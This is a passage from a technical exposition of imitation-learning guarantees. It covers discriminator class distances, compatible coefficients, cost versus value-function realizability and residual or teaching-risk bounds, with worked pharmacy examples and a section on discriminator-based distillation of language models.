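A high-risk order without a double-check gives 1 − 0 = 1, a high-risk order with one gives 1 − 1 = 0, and a low-risk order gives 0 either way. The weights are 1 and −1, so their absolute values sum to 2. No other combination gives the harm, because every cost on the pharmacy's four state-action pairs has exactly one set of weights on the three features and the constant. The compatible coefficient is therefore 2, and a class distance of ε allows at most 2ε more harm per order.

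The discriminator can now distinguish the assistant that double-checks only low-risk orders from the pharmacist. The assistant's average for "high-risk and checked" is 0 and the pharmacist's is 0.5, so the class distance rises from 0 to 0.5. The bound on the extra harm is 2 × 0.5 = 1, while the actual increase is 0.5. The bound is loose because no policy can change the share of high-risk orders, so one of the two gaps is always zero and the bound can be tightened from 2ε to ε.

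The coefficient also depends on the units of the harm. If each unchecked high-risk order costs 1,000 units of money, the weights are 1,000 and −1,000, and the coefficient is 2,000. A class distance of 0.01 then allows up to 20 extra units of money per order, or 2,000 in total at γ = 0.99. Whether harm is counted in orders or in money, the bound allows up to two extra unchecked high-risk orders per hundred. Xu and colleagues describe the coefficient as the minimum number of functions needed to represent the reward, but their formula adds up the absolute values of the weights. Two functions are enough here in either unit, yet the coefficient is 2 when harm is counted in orders and 2,000 when it is counted in money.

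### The errors inside the theorem

The policy-class error is the distance between the demonstrations and the closest policy available to the learner. Suppose the pharmacy assistant cannot see an order's risk and has to double-check every order with the same probability p. Its average for "double-checked" is p and its average for "high-risk and checked" is p/2, while the pharmacist's averages are both 0.5. The larger of the two gaps is smallest at p = 2/3, where both gaps equal 1/6. The theorem then allows up to 1/3 more harm, and the assistant actually leaves 1/6 of all orders high-risk and unchecked. Better training or more data cannot reduce this error, because no policy in the learner's class is closer to the demonstrations.

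The estimation error comes from having only m recorded state-action pairs from each policy. It equals

2·R_E + 2·R_I + 12Δ·√( log(2/δ) / m ),

where Δ is the largest absolute value of any function in the class. R_E and R_I are the Rademacher complexities of the class on the demonstrator's and the imitator's data. To get a complexity, attach +1 or −1 to each recorded pair by tossing a coin, find the function in the class that agrees best with these random signs, and average the agreement over many rounds of tossing. A rich class can fit even random signs fairly well and so has a high complexity.

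With 10,000 orders, Δ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.23. A standard bound for a finite class adds at most 0.08 for the pharmacy's seven functions, bringing the total to 0.31. The coefficient 2 doubles this, so the theorem allows 0.62 more harm per order. Since the worst assistant adds only 0.5, the theorem guarantees nothing about harm with 10,000 orders. Reducing the last term to 0.01 would take about 5.3 million orders.

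These figures mostly reflect the large constants in the proof. With 10,000 independent orders, the standard error of a feature's average is at most 0.005. A reader with the data and a short list of functions would therefore do better to compare the functions' averages directly. The theorem is more useful for classes too large to list. It also assumes independent samples, which holds for the pharmacy's orders but not for successive camera frames from a car.

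The training error is how much the trained policy's distance on the data exceeds the smallest distance any available policy could reach. Calculating it requires finding the best discriminator in the class for each policy, so the weaknesses of discriminator training affect this calculation too.

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the horizon factor 1/(1−γ) enters only once, while their bound for behavioural cloning contains its square.

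### Why the class needs its negatives

In the appendix, Xu and colleagues replace the absolute value of each gap with the class distance. But the class distance is the largest signed gap, so a large negative gap does not raise it. The step is valid if the class contains −D whenever it contains D, which is why the pharmacy's class included the negative of every feature. The paper assumes only that the class contains the zero function, which does not justify the step.

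In the pharmacy example, suppose the class contains the zero function and the three features but not their negatives. If an assistant never double-checks, its averages on the three features minus the demonstrator's are 0, −0.5 and −0.5. The largest gap, including that of the zero function, is 0, so the class distance is zero even though half of all orders are now high-risk and unchecked.

The theorem's statement subtracts in the opposite order, which detects this assistant but misses one that double-checks everything. That assistant has gaps of 0, −0.5 and 0, so its distance is zero even though staff time doubles from 0.5 to 1. Staff time has a coefficient of only 1, so this example shows that the theorem is false as stated, even with unlimited data.

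Adding the negative of every function to the class fixes this. The span and the coefficients do not change, because the weights could already have either sign. The distance stays the same or increases.

Whether a network class already contains its negatives depends on the last layer. Chen and colleagues' network ends in a weighted sum, so reversing the signs of the last weights turns D into −D. If a network ends in a sigmoid, the same reversal gives 1 − D, which works equally well because the constant cancels. The network in Xu and colleagues' example ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the class doesn't contain its negatives. For such a network, a reader can compute the distance in both directions and use the larger value.

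### The coefficient for a network

Asking whether the harm lies in the span is less informative when the discriminator is a neural network, because weighted sums of enough networks can approximate almost any function of their inputs. They cannot make up for a missing input, so if the discriminator never receives an order's risk, no sum can represent unchecked high-risk orders. When the inputs are sufficient, the usefulness of the guarantee depends on the coefficient.

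The hidden unit max(0, high-risk − double-checked) has weights 1 and −1, so its weight vector has length √2. If the class limits that length to 1, the weights must be scaled down, and the unit outputs at most about 0.71 for an unchecked high-risk order. Multiplying the output of this scaled unit by 1.41 gives the harm, so the coefficient is at most 1.41.

Harms that require many conditions at once can have much larger coefficients. Suppose a harm occurs only when 20 yes-or-no conditions all hold. A unit with weight 1 on each condition and an offset of −19 outputs 1 when they all hold and 0 otherwise. Its weights and offset together have length √(20 + 19²), or about 19.5. If the limit of 1 applies to this length, representing the harm with this unit takes a coefficient of about 19.5. A class distance of 0.05 would then allow up to 0.98 more harmful events per step, which is almost no restriction.

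A deeper network might build the same harm with a smaller total. The compatible coefficient is the smallest total over all constructions, so any explicit construction gives an upper bound on it.

An earlier paper, *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019), applies the span condition to the logarithm of the ratio ρ_π/ρ_E instead of to the reward. If that logarithm lies in the span for every policy the learner might choose, the paper's bound covers every bounded reward, whatever the harm's coefficient. But the bound also requires the demonstrator to visit every state-action pair with positive probability. The pharmacist never leaves a high-risk order unchecked, so the ratio is infinite for an assistant that does. The bound therefore does not apply to the pharmacy, or to any other setting where the demonstrator never takes the harmful action.

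### Discriminators for language models

Some recent work uses the same two-player training for distillation, in which a student language model learns to imitate a teacher model. The 2026 paper *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* describes a version in which the student has access only to the teacher's text, not to its weights, internal states or word probabilities. The student also has to receive feedback on the responses it currently writes, not only on a fixed set of examples.

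*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) uses a discriminator to provide this feedback. The discriminator learns to tell the student's responses from the teacher's, and its output is the student's reward. The discriminator keeps training alongside the student, so the reward changes as the student improves. The paper reports that this consistently did better than the usual method of training the student directly on the teacher's responses. In an automatic evaluation on conversational prompts, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat.

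In the terms used above, a prompt is a state and a whole response is an action. If each conversation ends after one response, the horizon factor is 1. A bound like Xu and colleagues' would then limit how much more often the student's responses have some harmful property than the teacher's do. In their abstract, Ye and colleagues claim no such bound for any cost and rely on experiments. Their comparison uses average scores from another language model, GPT-4o, and an average can hide rare harms. If one response in a thousand recommended a dangerous dose and got the lowest possible score, the average would fall by at most a thousandth of the scale.

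Ye and colleagues describe the discriminator's feedback as stable, while *SODA* (2026) describes their method as severely unstable and prohibitively memory-intensive. *SODA* proposes a competing method, so its criticism needs independent confirmation. Stability would matter for a guarantee because a discriminator that falls far short of the best in its class can make the class distance look small.

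Even if the discriminator were stable, the coefficient would still have to be found. To bound the share of responses that recommend a dangerous dose, someone would have to build a detector for such responses as a weighted sum of functions in the discriminator class, then add up the absolute values of the weights.

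## Whether the class must contain the cost or its long-run value

The span and the compatible coefficient show whether a class can represent a given cost. That was enough in the pharmacy, because no action affected a later order. When actions do have later effects, some theorems instead require the class to contain the cost's value function, which gives the expected total cost from a state and action onward. Papers call both assumptions realizability, but a class can satisfy one and fail the other.

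Suppose the pharmacy installs a scanner. A shift has 100 orders, and the assistant can double-check an order only while the scanner is on. The assistant may log the scanner off after any order, and nobody can log it on again until the shift ends. The pharmacist never logs off. The harm is still 1 for each high-risk order that goes out without a double-check.

Logging off after order t causes no harm at that order. But the remaining 100 − t orders then go out unchecked, and half of them are high-risk, so the expected later harm is (100 − t)/2, or 49.5 after the first order. The harm at each order depends only on its risk and whether the assistant double-checked it. The value function also depends on what logging off does, how many orders are left and whether anyone can log back on.

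Q_π(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and then following policy π. V_π(s) is the average of Q_π(s, a) over the actions π takes in s. The state here includes the number of the order.

### Three ways to compare two policies

Swamy and colleagues sort imitation methods by the averages, or "moments", that the discriminator compares.

The class distance used so far compares "reward moments", the totals of a function f over whole runs, and the class must contain the cost. Recordings are enough to estimate the demonstrator's totals, but estimating the imitator's requires running it in the real environment or an accurate simulator.

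A method that matches "off-policy Q moments", such as behavioural cloning, never runs the imitator. At each recorded state, it compares f for the action the imitator would choose with f for the recorded action. The class of functions f must contain the value function Q_π of every policy π the learner might end up with. Swamy and colleagues note that such a class can be far more complex than a class of costs, because it has to represent both the environment's dynamics and the choices of any policy.

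"On-policy Q moments" use the states that the imitator reaches. For each state, the demonstrator gives the action they would have taken, and the method compares f for that action with f for the imitator's action. DAgger, a 2011 method in which the demonstrator repeatedly labels the imitator's states, works this way. The demonstrator must be available to label states during training, but the class only has to contain the demonstrator's own value function.

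Suppose the class contains only the harm and its negative, and the imitator logs off after the first order but otherwise copies the pharmacist. Reward matching detects all 49.5 extra unchecked high-risk orders. The distances computed on the pharmacist's states and on the imitator's states are both zero, even though the class contains the harm. The scanner is always on in the pharmacist's states, and the imitator double-checks the same orders there as she does. The imitator's states include some where the scanner is off, but the pharmacist could not double-check anything in those states either.

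### Deriving a bound for values

The bound for values on the imitator's states rests on an identity known as the performance difference lemma. Write Q_E and V_E for the demonstrator's value functions and follow the imitator for T steps. The demonstrator's expected total cost is the average of V_E(s₁), and this can be written as a sum of differences along the imitator's path:

V_E(s₁) = Σₜ ( V_E(sₜ) − V_E(sₜ₊₁) ), with V_E = 0 after the last step.

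Subtract this from the imitator's total cost. The immediate cost plus the expected value of the next state is Q_E, so

imitator's total − demonstrator's total = average over the imitator's runs of Σₜ ( Q_E(sₜ, aₜ) − V_E(sₜ) ).

Each term measures how much worse the imitator's action is than the demonstrator's, if the demonstrator took over straight afterwards. Nobody knows Q_E, but if it is in the class, the sum cannot exceed the largest value that any f in the class gives:

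extra cost ≤ max over f of the average of Σₜ ( f(sₜ, aₜ) − average of f(sₜ, a) over the demonstrator's actions ).

Both averages use the same state, so any part of f that depends on the state alone cancels. The class therefore only has to represent how f differs between actions in each state. In the span theorem, which compares policies on different states, only a constant cancels.

To compare the three kinds of matching, Swamy and colleagues rescale all functions to lie between −½ and ½, dividing costs by 2 and values by 2T. The training error per step on this scale is ε. For values on the demonstrator's states, undoing the rescaling multiplies the error by 2T, and summing over T steps gives 2εT². For costs, undoing the rescaling multiplies the error by only 2, so the sum is 2εT.

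The extra harm can actually grow quadratically with the number of orders. Suppose an imitator logs off after the first of 100 orders with probability 0.1 and otherwise copies the pharmacist. If the class contains the right value function, the rescaled error on the pharmacist's states is about 0.00025 per order, and the extra harm is 4.95. Doubling both the number of orders and the probability of logging off leaves the error per order almost unchanged but raises the extra harm to 19.9. The bound 2εT² is exact in both cases. Swamy and colleagues use a similar example, in which one mistake sends the learner permanently over a cliff, to prove that no analysis of these methods can give a better bound in general.

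### Recoverability

For values on the imitator's states, the growth depends on how much damage one action can do before the demonstrator would have put it right. Swamy and colleagues call a demonstrator and a class H-recoverable if, for every state s, action a and function f in the class,

| f(s, a) − average of f(s, a′) over the demonstrator's actions | < H.

No comparison on the rescaled functions can then exceed H/(2T). They assume a training procedure whose error is a fraction ε of the largest possible comparison, so the bound becomes ε · H/(2T) · 2T · T = εHT.

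When the class contains the harm's value function, the worst single action in the scanner example is to leave a high-risk first order unchecked and then log off. The harm from this action is 1 + 49.5 = 50.5, so H must be just above 50.5. If the pharmacy let anyone log the scanner back on after an order, and the pharmacist would do so, the harm from the same action would be 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, because only one more order would go out unchecked.

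| | Costs | Values on the imitator's states | Values on the demonstrator's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class must contain | The immediate cost | The demonstrator's value function | The value function of every policy the learner might choose |
| Needed besides recordings | Runs of the imitator | Runs of the imitator and a demonstrator who answers questions | Nothing |
| Bound on extra total cost | 2εT | εHT | 2εT² |
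| The bound at ε = 0.001 and T = 100 | 0.2 | About 0.15 if H = 1.5, about 5 if H = 50.5 | 20 |

A low H means that the demonstrator would recover from a mistake, but the imitator may not. An imitator that logs off after the first order and leaves the scanner off still causes 49.5 units of harm under the new rules. The lemma assigns 0.5 units to each of 99 orders, because the pharmacist would have logged back on each time, whereas under the old rules it assigns all the harm to the first order.

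Matching costs has the better bound, but unrecoverable mistakes can still do harm. If an imitator logs off with probability 0.001 after each order and cannot log back on, the expected harm is 2.4 per shift of 100 orders and 9.3 per shift of 200. The harm per order stays constant only if the probability of logging off falls roughly in inverse proportion to shift length. Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that neither kind of on-policy matching is a "silver bullet" for such problems.

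### A method whose discriminators must represent values

Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, study a learner that sees what the demonstrator observed but not what the demonstrator did, like a robot watching someone perform a task. Their algorithm trains a separate policy for each step, in order:

1. Fix the policies for all earlier steps and run them to reach step t.
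2. Try random actions there and record the observations that follow.
3. Choose the policy for step t that brings the distribution of observations at step t+1 as close as possible to the demonstrator's, according to a discriminator class for that step.

The theorem assumes that each step's discriminator class contains the demonstrator's value function for that step. In the model, the only cost arises at the last step, so at step 30 of 50 there is no cost to represent. What matters at step 30 is how the task would end if the demonstrator took over. The method still looks like cost matching, because the discriminators take observations from each policy.

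Even that is not enough for a clean guarantee. Take any discriminator g for step t+1 and compute its expected value after the demonstrator acts at step t. The result is a function of the observation at step t, and the class for step t should contain it too. The inherent Bellman error measures how far the class can fall short of this. With high probability, the extra cost is at most

T² · (average Bellman error) + T² · ε.

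More data reduces ε but not the Bellman error. At T = 50, a Bellman error of 0.001 contributes 2.5 to the bound, although the cost in this model never exceeds 1. The Bellman error would have to be 0.00004 to bring that contribution down to 0.1.

A designer cannot solve this problem by admitting all bounded functions. Sun and colleagues prove that when the number of possible observations is very large, samples from the demonstrator and from a perfect imitator will almost surely have no observation in common. An unlimited discriminator then separates them as easily as it separates the demonstrator from a bad imitator. Adding only a few functions is also difficult, because the class at step t must represent the expectation of each function added at step t+1.

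The Bellman error vanishes when the environment and the demonstrator change smoothly with the observation, because the class can then consist of all functions with a limited slope. However, the amount of data required then grows exponentially with the dimension of the observations. The error also vanishes when a known grouping of observations preserves everything relevant to costs, actions and transitions, or when the demonstrator will take over for a single step whenever asked. Having the demonstrator take over improves the bound to T · ε, which is 0.05 at T = 50 and ε = 0.001.

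Missing actions by themselves make the problem harder. *MobILE* (Kidambi, Chang and Sun, 2021) shows an exponential gap between the number of samples needed with and without actions.

### How to tell which assumption a theorem makes

The quickest way to tell which one a theorem requires is to find the line that states what belongs to the class. If r or c appears there, the class must contain the cost; if Q or V appears, it must contain a value function, and the superscript usually shows which policy's. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), for example, requires that the class contain Q^{π_E}, where π_E is the demonstrator's policy.

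When no such line exists, the reader can use the proof to identify the function the class has to contain. It is the unknown function in the expression just before the first inequality that introduces a maximum over the class. In the derivation above, it was Q_E.

The range of the discriminators is a weaker clue. Swamy and colleagues let costs run from −1 to 1 and values from −T to T, but in the setting of Sun and colleagues, values lie between 0 and 1 because only the last step has a cost. Whether the method compares observations or actions is not a reliable clue either, given the algorithm of Sun and colleagues.

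In a task with one step the question does not arise, because the immediate cost is the total cost.

### When the class contains nothing but the true cost

Matching costs puts the lightest demand on the class, but Swamy and colleagues point out that it can require more computation. If each of 2 actions leads to a new state at every one of 20 steps, a learner that matches costs may have to search through about a million action sequences. A learner that matches values chooses between 2 actions at each of 20 given states, or 40 options in all.

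In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) show that the learner can also need more data. They prove that even when it knows the true reward exactly, because its class contains no other function, the number of rounds it needs can grow with the number of states. This is true even if it can query the demonstrator in every round.

A pharmacy can illustrate their two-step construction. One common drug makes up 80% of orders, and 1,000 rare drugs make up 0.02% each. For every order, the assistant, who is the learner, enters one of two shelf codes. One code brings the right drug and the other brings the wrong one. For each rare drug, a coin toss has decided which code is right. The pharmacist knows all the codes. The harm is 1 when a patient receives the wrong drug, and the assistant knows this too. In each round of training, one random order arrives, and the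 assistant enters a code and sees which drug comes out. The assistant may also ask the pharmacist for her code.

The harm function identifies a wrong drug once it has arrived. It contains no information about which code brings it. If a rare drug never came up in training, both codes remain equally likely to be right, and whatever the assistant does, it is wrong half the time on average. After n rounds a given rare drug is still unseen with probability (1 − 0.0002)ⁿ, so the expected rate of wrong drugs is at least

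½ · 0.2 · (1 − 0.0002)ⁿ.

This stays above 5% for every n below 2,500. In general, with X rare starting states and a permitted error of ε, the learner needs at least X/(8ε) rounds. If the same 20% of orders were spread over a million rare drugs, the learner would need at least 2.5 million rounds, even though the class would still contain only one function.

The basic guarantee still holds with any number of drugs, but the theorem shows that a small class does not guarantee that a small distance is easy to reach. A finished assistant is still easy to check. By a standard inequality, about 740 random test orders are enough to estimate its rate of wrong drugs to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, whether there are a thousand rare drugs or a million. So a reader is much better off with a measured distance than with only a theorem about how training should turn out.

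### What a representable value function changes

In the shelf-code example, the demonstrator's value function differs between the two codes, so it contains exactly the information that the harm function lacks. Viano and colleagues give an algorithm, OVI, that uses this information. For each step, it runs the policies already learned, asks the demonstrator for an action in the states they reach, then alternates between two updates. One finds the value function in the class that assigns the demonstrator's actions the highest value relative to the current policy's. The other shifts the policy towards actions with high values under that function.

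The number of questions to the demonstrator grows with the logarithm of the number of functions in the class, not with the number of states. It also grows as 1/ε⁴ in general, so halving the error ε can take 16 times as many questions, or four times as many if the class is convex.

This does not make the shelf codes easy to learn. A designer who doesn't know the codes must include a value function for every possible assignment, which for 1,000 drugs means 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 693 and grows in proportion to the number of drugs, as Viano and colleagues point out. The saving comes only when the designer can write down a small class that contains the right value function, which requires knowledge of the dynamics.

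The learner also needs to be able to question the demonstrator. Suppose a starting state has two actions. One ends the task, and the other leads to a detour where one of two further actions costs 1 and the other nothing. The demonstrator always ends the task at once, but would choose correctly on the detour, so both starting actions have the same value under the demonstrator. A learner that derives its policy only from such values takes the detour half the time. Recordings never show what to do there, so in at least one version of the task it chooses wrongly at least half the time. Its expected extra cost is then at least ¼, even with unlimited recordings. A method that copied the demonstrator's first action would avoid this problem. But Viano and colleagues build a larger version, with many rare starting states, where every method that uses only recordings fails unless the number of recordings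 is proportional to X/ε.

Their experiments test whether using values helps when the learner is small. In four simulated control tasks, the demonstrator was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. OVI kept performing well as the learner's layers shrank to 2 units, while behavioural cloning and DAgger got worse. As in Ho and Ermon's experiments, the scores measure only reward on the task. In a further, artificial task, OVI learned to match the demonstrator's reward, but the distribution of its trajectories stayed as far from the demonstrator's as before. This matters to someone concerned about a particular harm. OVI's guarantee covers every cost whose value function under the demonstrator is in the class, but an imitator that behaves differently from the demonstrator may do worse than it on any other cost.

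### A simple harm with a complicated value

The features "high-risk" and "high-risk and checked" can represent the harm in the scanner example. Neither indicates whether the assistant has logged off, so the harm's value function is outside the class. Adding a feature for logging off helps only partly. A weighted sum gives that feature the same weight all day, but the true value of logging off falls from 49.5 after the first order to 0 after the last. The best single weight is wrong by almost 25 orders at both ends of the shift. To represent the value exactly, the class also needs the product of logging off and the number of orders left.

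The value function can change even when the harm does not. Once the pharmacy lets people log the scanner back on, the value of logging off drops to 0.5 for all but the last order, and the single weight that failed before is now nearly right. The reverse change would move a value function out of a class that used to contain it. A guarantee about values therefore needs to be checked again whenever the environment or the demonstrator's way of correcting mistakes changes. With a guarantee about costs, only the distance needs to be measured again, because the harm stays in the class.

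For language models, the distinction depends on what counts as an action. If an action is a whole response and the conversation then ends, the task has one step, and the class needs only a detector of dangerous doses in finished responses. If each word or word fragment is an action and the method compares values, the class must contain the probability that a partial response will end in a dangerous dose when the demonstrator completes it. Viano and colleagues describe the corresponding requirement for reasoning tasks as a model that can judge each step, not only the final answer. Their lower bound for known rewards does not apply to text, because the effect of adding a word is known in advance. However, the method still doesn't know how the demonstrator would continue, and a class built from detectors of finished responses may be unable to represent that.

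## Measuring how much of a harm lies outside the class

The guarantees so far require that the class contain the cost or its value function, or at least that the cost be a weighted sum of functions in the class. Many real harms do not meet this requirement, but a reader can measure the part of a harm that the class cannot represent and add an allowance for it to the bound.

### Splitting the harm

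Write h(s, a) for the harm, and let d be the class distance between imitator and demonstrator. The procedure has three steps:

1. Among all functions in the span, find the function f that makes the largest absolute value of h − f, over all state-action pairs, as small as possible.
2. Call the difference h − f the residual, and write e for its largest absolute value.
3. Work out K, the compatible coefficient of f.

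Then

imitator's expected harm − demonstrator's expected harm ≤ 2e + K·d.

To prove this, we write h as f plus the residual. The excess harm is then the difference in the average of f plus the difference in the average of the residual. The first difference is at most K·d by the argument for costs in the span. The second is at most 2e, because the residual lies between −e and e at every state-action pair, and so does its average under any policy.

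For total discounted harm, divide by 1−γ:

excess total harm ≤ (2e + K·d) / (1−γ).

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) prove a more general version in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*. They study generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce data, such as images, that a discriminator cannot tell from real examples. Their proof works for any two probability distributions, so it also applies to occupancy measures. Their assumption that the class contains the negative of each of its functions avoids the gap in Xu and colleagues' theorem.

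If there are few enough state-action pairs to list and the class has a finite number of features, step 1 is a linear programme, which ordinary software can solve exactly. If there are too many pairs to list, a sample gives only a lower bound on e, because it may miss the pair with the largest residual.

In the pharmacy, the class has the features "high-risk" and "double-checked", and the best approximation is

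f = 1/4 + ("high-risk")/2 − ("double-checked")/2.

| Order | Harm | f | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, double-checked | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| High-risk, unchecked | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Low-risk, double-checked | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Low-risk, unchecked | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

No other weights do better. As before, any function in the span has the same total on the two middle rows as on the first and last rows, but the harm's two totals differ by 1. The four residuals must make up this difference, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more in size.

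The assistant that double-checks only low-risk orders has a class distance of zero from the pharmacist, so the bound on its excess harm is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 per order. Its actual excess is also 0.5. The bound is correct but rules nothing out, because no assistant's excess could be above 0.5 when only half of all orders are high-risk.

### When the bound is exact

For a finite list of state-action pairs, 2e always equals the largest difference in average harm between two distributions over the list that give every function in the class the same average. The match is exact because of the duality theorem of linear programming. Zhang and colleagues use a related argument for inputs that form a compact set. They show that if the span of a class cannot approximate every continuous function, there are two different distributions that give every function in the class the same average.

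In the pharmacy, the two distributions are the occupancy measures of the pharmacist and the reversed assistant. In other settings, there may be no policies that produce the worst two distributions, because the environment limits which states occur and how often. The actual demonstrator would also have to produce one of the two. The term 2e does not reflect either restriction.

Suppose a different pharmacist double-checks every order. The class and the harm are the same, so the bound at distance zero is still 0.5. But the only assistant that matches her average of 1 on "double-checked" also double-checks every order and causes no harm.

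A one-sided approximation gives the right answer here. Look for a function g in the span that is at least as large as the harm at every state-action pair. Then

imitator's harm ≤ imitator's average of g ≤ demonstrator's average of g + K·d,

where K is now the coefficient of g. For the pharmacist who double-checks everything, g can be 1 − "double-checked". Her average of g is 0 and the coefficient is 1, so the imitator's harm is at most d. The class covers the harm for this demonstrator even though the harm is outside the span. For the original pharmacist, who leaves low-risk orders unchecked, every such g averages at least 0.5, and the one-sided method gives no improvement.

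### Closer approximations and larger weights

A richer class may contain many approximations to a harm, and the closest one may need very large weights. The function with the smallest residual then does not always give the smallest bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the coefficient vary. If e(K) is the smallest largest residual that functions with coefficient at most K can achieve, the excess harm is at most

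the minimum over K of 2·e(K) + K·d.

For example, suppose e(K) = 1/K, so doubling the weights halves the residual. The bound is smallest at K = √(2/d), where it equals 2√(2d). A class distance of d = 0.01 gives K ≈ 14 and a bound of 0.28. Reducing the bound to a tenth of that, 0.028, requires a distance of 0.0001, which is a hundred times smaller.

The relation can be much worse with many inputs. Zhang and colleagues consider a discriminator class of single ReLU neurons with weights of limited length. Weighted sums of these neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs, so a class distance of zero means that the two distributions are identical. A small positive distance is much less informative. For functions between −1 and 1 that change no faster than their inputs, the bound grows roughly as d^(2/(n+3)), where d is the class distance and n is the number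 of inputs. With 17 inputs the exponent is 1/10, so halving the bound requires a class distance about a thousand times smaller.

Sharp thresholds cause a separate problem. Suppose doses can take any value, and the harm is 1 above 100 mg and 0 otherwise. A continuous discriminator gives nearly the same output at 99.99 mg and at 100.01 mg, while the harm jumps from 0 to 1. The residual is therefore at least 1/2 for every continuous f, so the bound is at least 1, and every policy satisfies it.

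The one-sided method works better for such a harm. Let g rise in a straight line from 0 at 95 mg to 1 at 100 mg, and stay at 1 above that. If the pharmacist exceeds 95 mg in two orders per thousand, the average of g over her orders is at most 0.002, and the fraction of orders in which the imitator exceeds 100 mg is at most 0.002 + K·d. Starting the rise closer to 100 mg counts fewer of her safe doses toward the bound, but it makes the line steeper, which raises K.

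### From "graceful degradation" to representation error

The earliest of these guarantees, by Abbeel and Ng, already considers a residual. Near the end of their theory section, they take the true reward to be w·φ(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) is the residual. They state that the imitator then performs worse than the demonstrator by at most a constant times the largest absolute value of ε, and they call this a "graceful degradation" of performance. They do not specify the constant. If the residual is the only part of the reward that the guarantee doesn't cover, the discounted bound above gives a constant of 2/(1−γ), which is 200 at γ = 0.99.

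Syed and Schapire turned the remark into a term of their theorem, the representation error ε_R. This is the smallest value, over all allowed weights, of the largest gap between the true reward and the weighted sum of features. They prove that the imitator's total reward is at least the demonstrator's total plus v* − ε, but only for an ε larger than 2ε_R/(1−γ) plus some smaller computational errors. More data cannot bring ε below this level. In their setting a reward built from the features lies between −1 and 1, so at γ = 0.99 totals run from −100 to 100. A representation error of 0.01 adds 2 to ε, which is 1% of that range, so "graceful" is a fair description for an ordinary reward with a small error everywhere.

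Representation error also increases the number of training rounds and demonstrations the guarantee requires. Suppose a designer wants ε = 3 at γ = 0.99. With no representation error, the whole 3 can go towards errors from limited data and limited training. With ε_R = 0.01, only 1 remains for them. Both requirements scale with the inverse square of what remains, so each becomes nine times as large.

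Representation error can exceed e because its definition allows no added constant and limits the weights. In the pharmacy, the best weights for the harm without a constant are 2/3 on "high-risk" and −1/3 on "double-checked". The largest residual is then 1/3 instead of 1/4, which raises the bound at distance zero from 0.5 to 0.67. A reader can always add a constant and use the smaller number.

Much recent theory, including *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still assumes that the residual is zero. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) lets the demonstrator's policy lie outside the set of policies available to the learner, but it still requires the true reward to belong to the reward class, so it does not cover harms outside that class.

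For guarantees that rely on value functions, *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) notes that a worst-case approximation error would add a term of the same order to its bounds. The paper omits a formal statement on the grounds that a uniform limit on the error is too strong an assumption to be interesting. It instead raises the question of whether the approximation has to be good only at the state-action pairs the demonstrator visits.

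A class of costs must also represent the harm accurately at state-action pairs outside the demonstrations. The pharmacist never leaves a high-risk order unchecked, so the function that is zero everywhere equals the harm at every pair she visits. Its residual is zero on her data but 1 on an unchecked high-risk order. Measuring the residual only on demonstrations therefore misses the harms that a good demonstrator avoids.

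A residual in a value function can also add to the bound at every step. In the derivation for the imitator's states, each of the T comparisons may be wrong by up to 2e, which adds 2eT to the bound. Over a shift of 100 orders, a residual of a quarter of an order adds 50 unchecked high-risk orders, at least as many as an assistant that never double-checks would cause on average.

### Teaching risk

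Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure the missing part of a reward by its direction. They assume the true reward is w·φ(s), where the weight vector w has length 1. The demonstrator, whom they call the teacher, knows the features φ(s), but the learner receives only A·φ(s) for some matrix A. The matrix may drop some features, as when a car lacks a sensor, or mix them.

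Changes in the feature vector along a direction v with A·v = 0 make no difference to what the learner receives. The teaching risk ρ is the largest value of w·v over all such v of length at most 1, which equals the length of the part of w that lies in these unseen directions. A risk of 0 means the learner's features can express the whole reward, and a risk of 1 means they can express none of it.

Let μ_T and μ_L be the feature expectations of teacher and learner, measured in the true features. Their first theorem assumes that the two look nearly alike to the learner, so that the length of A·(μ_T − μ_L) is less than ε. Then

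difference in true reward < ε/σ + ρ·D.

D is the largest distance between the true feature expectations of any two policies. σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction perpendicular to all the unseen directions. For instance, if a sensor records a feature at a tenth of its true size, σ can be 0.1, and an apparent error of 0.05 may correspond to a true error of 0.5.

The proof splits the vector μ_L − μ_T into an unseen part and a part perpendicular to it:

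- By the definition of ρ, the unseen part changes the reward by at most ρ times its own length. That length is at most D, because a component of a vector cannot be longer than the vector itself.
- The perpendicular part is all that the learner receives, so multiplying it by A gives a vector shorter than ε. Since A stretches it by at least σ, its length is less than ε/σ. The weights have length 1, so the change in reward is also less than ε/σ.

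Adding the two changes gives the theorem.

To fit the pharmacy example into this setting, we first need to define its true features. We use four, one for each row of the table above, each equal to 1 for that kind of order and 0 otherwise. The harm's weight vector is then (0, 1, 0, 0), which has length 1. The learner observes "high-risk", "double-checked" and a constant. The only direction it cannot observe is (1/2, −1/2, −1/2, 1/2), and the harm's component along that direction has length 1/2, so the teaching risk is 0.5.

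The pharmacist's true feature averages are (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2) and the reversed assistant's are (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0). The distance between them is 1, the largest possible between two assistants. The theorem's limit on the difference in harm is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which again equals the actual difference. The two methods use the same residual here. Its four values are all 1/4 in size, so its maximum is 1/4 and its length is 1/2. Without the constant in the learner's view, the teaching risk would be 0.58.

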